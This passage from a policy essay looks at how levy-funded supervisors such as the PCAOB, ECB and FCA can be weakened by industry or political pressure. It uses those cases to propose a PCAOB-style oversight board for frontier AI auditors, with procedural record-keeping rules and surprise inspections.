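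Critics of the plan argued that an agency with guaranteed business would have less reason to do good work. They also worried that investors would treat a rating as officially approved if a public body had picked the agency, and that the board would have to judge which agencies were accurate. The Gujarat experiment reduced the first problem by paying accurate auditors more. That is harder to do for bonds, because it can take years to learn whether a rating was right. In 2013 the European Union adopted a limited form of rotation, which requires issuers of one especially complex kind of security to change agencies after four years.

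### How an industry can still weaken its supervisor

A levy removes the problem that Jiang and colleagues found. S&P could lose a customer by giving one low rating, but a bank that gets a bad report from the ECB still owes the same fee and can't hire a different supervisor.

This protection fails if firms can choose their supervisor. Before 2008, an American bank could change its legal form and move to another federal agency, taking its fees with it. The mortgage lender Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which let serious lending problems continue for years. The bank failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency. A levy on AI developers could create the same problem if they could choose which state supervised them.

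Supervisors are also lenient for reasons other than money. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered the ratings of the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The difference was related to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to the supervisors' resources. The paper found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient in order to get jobs at banks.

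Even where no single firm can threaten a supervisor's income, the industry as a whole can ask politicians for a smaller budget and weaker rules. The PCAOB's levy didn't prevent its budget from growing by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, to $399.7 million. But in 2025 the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). The SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, then replaced most of its members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms that the board inspects (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

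*PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the levy by nearly a fifth. It planned to shrink its staff from 864 to 817 and cut the chair's salary by 52%, to about $323,000. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent.

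The board has also given up some of its plans for closer oversight. In November 2024 it adopted two rules that would have made accounting firms report more about themselves, but it withdrew both within three months. A board member complained about this in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. In June 2026 the board proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. The board exists to protect investors, and closing the office would remove one of the few counterweights to the accounting firms.

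These changes suit the accounting firms, which had objected to the previous chair's plans for wider oversight, but the firms may not have caused them. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had opposed the board's high salaries as early as 2007, and he regards the levy as a tax on listed companies, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The SEC itself lost about 15% of its staff in 2025. The PCAOB had also underspent its budget by an average of more than 7% since 2018, so it may not have needed some of the money that was cut.

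The evidence on enforcement is mixed too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* shows that the board completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, about its usual number, but 31 of them came before the previous chair left that summer. A new board needs time to start cases, so the slowdown may be temporary. Logothetis says he wants to return to the basics of rigorous auditing, and the board plans to focus more on firms' quality control systems in its inspections.

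Accounting firms and their clients also want different things, since companies would like to buy less auditing and the firms would like to sell more of it, with fewer inspections. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC eased rules adopted after Enron. A supervisor can sometimes use one group's support against the other, but both would be happy with a smaller PCAOB.

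On this evidence, a levy protected the board from individual companies but not from a government that wanted it to do less. The ECB and the FCA have more control over their own money.

| Supervisor | Latest total | Who pays | Who approves the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | €690.0 million in fees for 2025 | About 2,000 banks and groups | The ECB itself |
| FCA | £788.9 million for 2026/27 | The firms it regulates | The FCA's own board |
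| PCAOB | $350 million for 2027 | Listed companies and brokers | The SEC |

The FCA still has to consult the firms that pay. It refused a trade body's request to delay an increase in minimum fees, although it had paused the same increase in 2023 to help smaller firms. It accepted another complaint and stopped charging insurance sellers for a project unrelated to them. Such consultation helps correct mistakes without letting the industry set the total. But the FCA's overall funding requirement rose by only 0.7%, which is probably a cut after inflation. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on regulated fees and levies for 2026/27* describes the rise as the smallest in a decade.

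Letting a supervisor set its own levy makes political pressure harder to apply, but it also removes a check on waste. An outside auditor could review the spending afterwards, without the power to block the next budget. A legislature could also set a minimum budget that rises with the number of models to check. Fixed terms for board members would help less in the United States. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that had protected PCAOB board members from dismissal without good cause, and SEC chairs have since replaced the board's leaders several times.

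### An oversight board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues list credible oversight of auditors as the first thing frontier AI auditing needs. They want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop for a favorable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Stein and colleagues want AI safety institutes to review other auditors' work and identify best practices. A board like the PCAOB could do all of this while developers keep paying for their own audits.

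A board with 15 staff would be cheap to run. The PCAOB budgeted $272.9 million for staff in 2026, or about $334,000 per employee. At that rate, the board's staff would cost $5 million a year. If the board also repeated one four-month audit in full, its total cost would be $8.1 million to $11.4 million, an average of $1.4 million to $1.9 million for each of six developers.

With only six companies paying, such a board would be easier to influence than the PCAOB, and all six might prefer lenient auditors. A British professional body has complained that a small anti-money-laundering office gets too much of its funding from its few largest payers. An AI board would get the same complaint from companies with far more political influence. Some tax money, or a charge on large business customers who rely on the audits, would give the board other supporters when developers ask for cuts.

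The PCAOB can also compare an audit with detailed standards, which frontier AI lacks. An AI board could start with procedural rules requiring auditors to keep complete transcripts, record how many tokens and attempts they allowed, and list every request for access that the developer refused. An inspector can check such records without deciding which test is best. The list would be especially useful because the public doesn't see these refusals now.

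Inspections would have to be much faster than in accounting. The PCAOB's reports on the largest firms often appear more than a year after the audits they discuss, which would be too late for most frontier models. An AI board would need to inspect some audits while they are under way, and not tell the auditors which ones until the last moment. It should also announce serious charges early. The PCAOB must keep disciplinary cases confidential until they end, so a firm that contests a charge can keep selling audits to clients who don't know about it.

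Even a well-run board couldn't fix an audit that was too narrow from the start, so the law would still need to set a minimum scope. The law could also let the board assign the auditor, as Franken proposed for credit ratings. That would cost very little, because the board would already know which auditors do good work and developers would already be paying for the audits.
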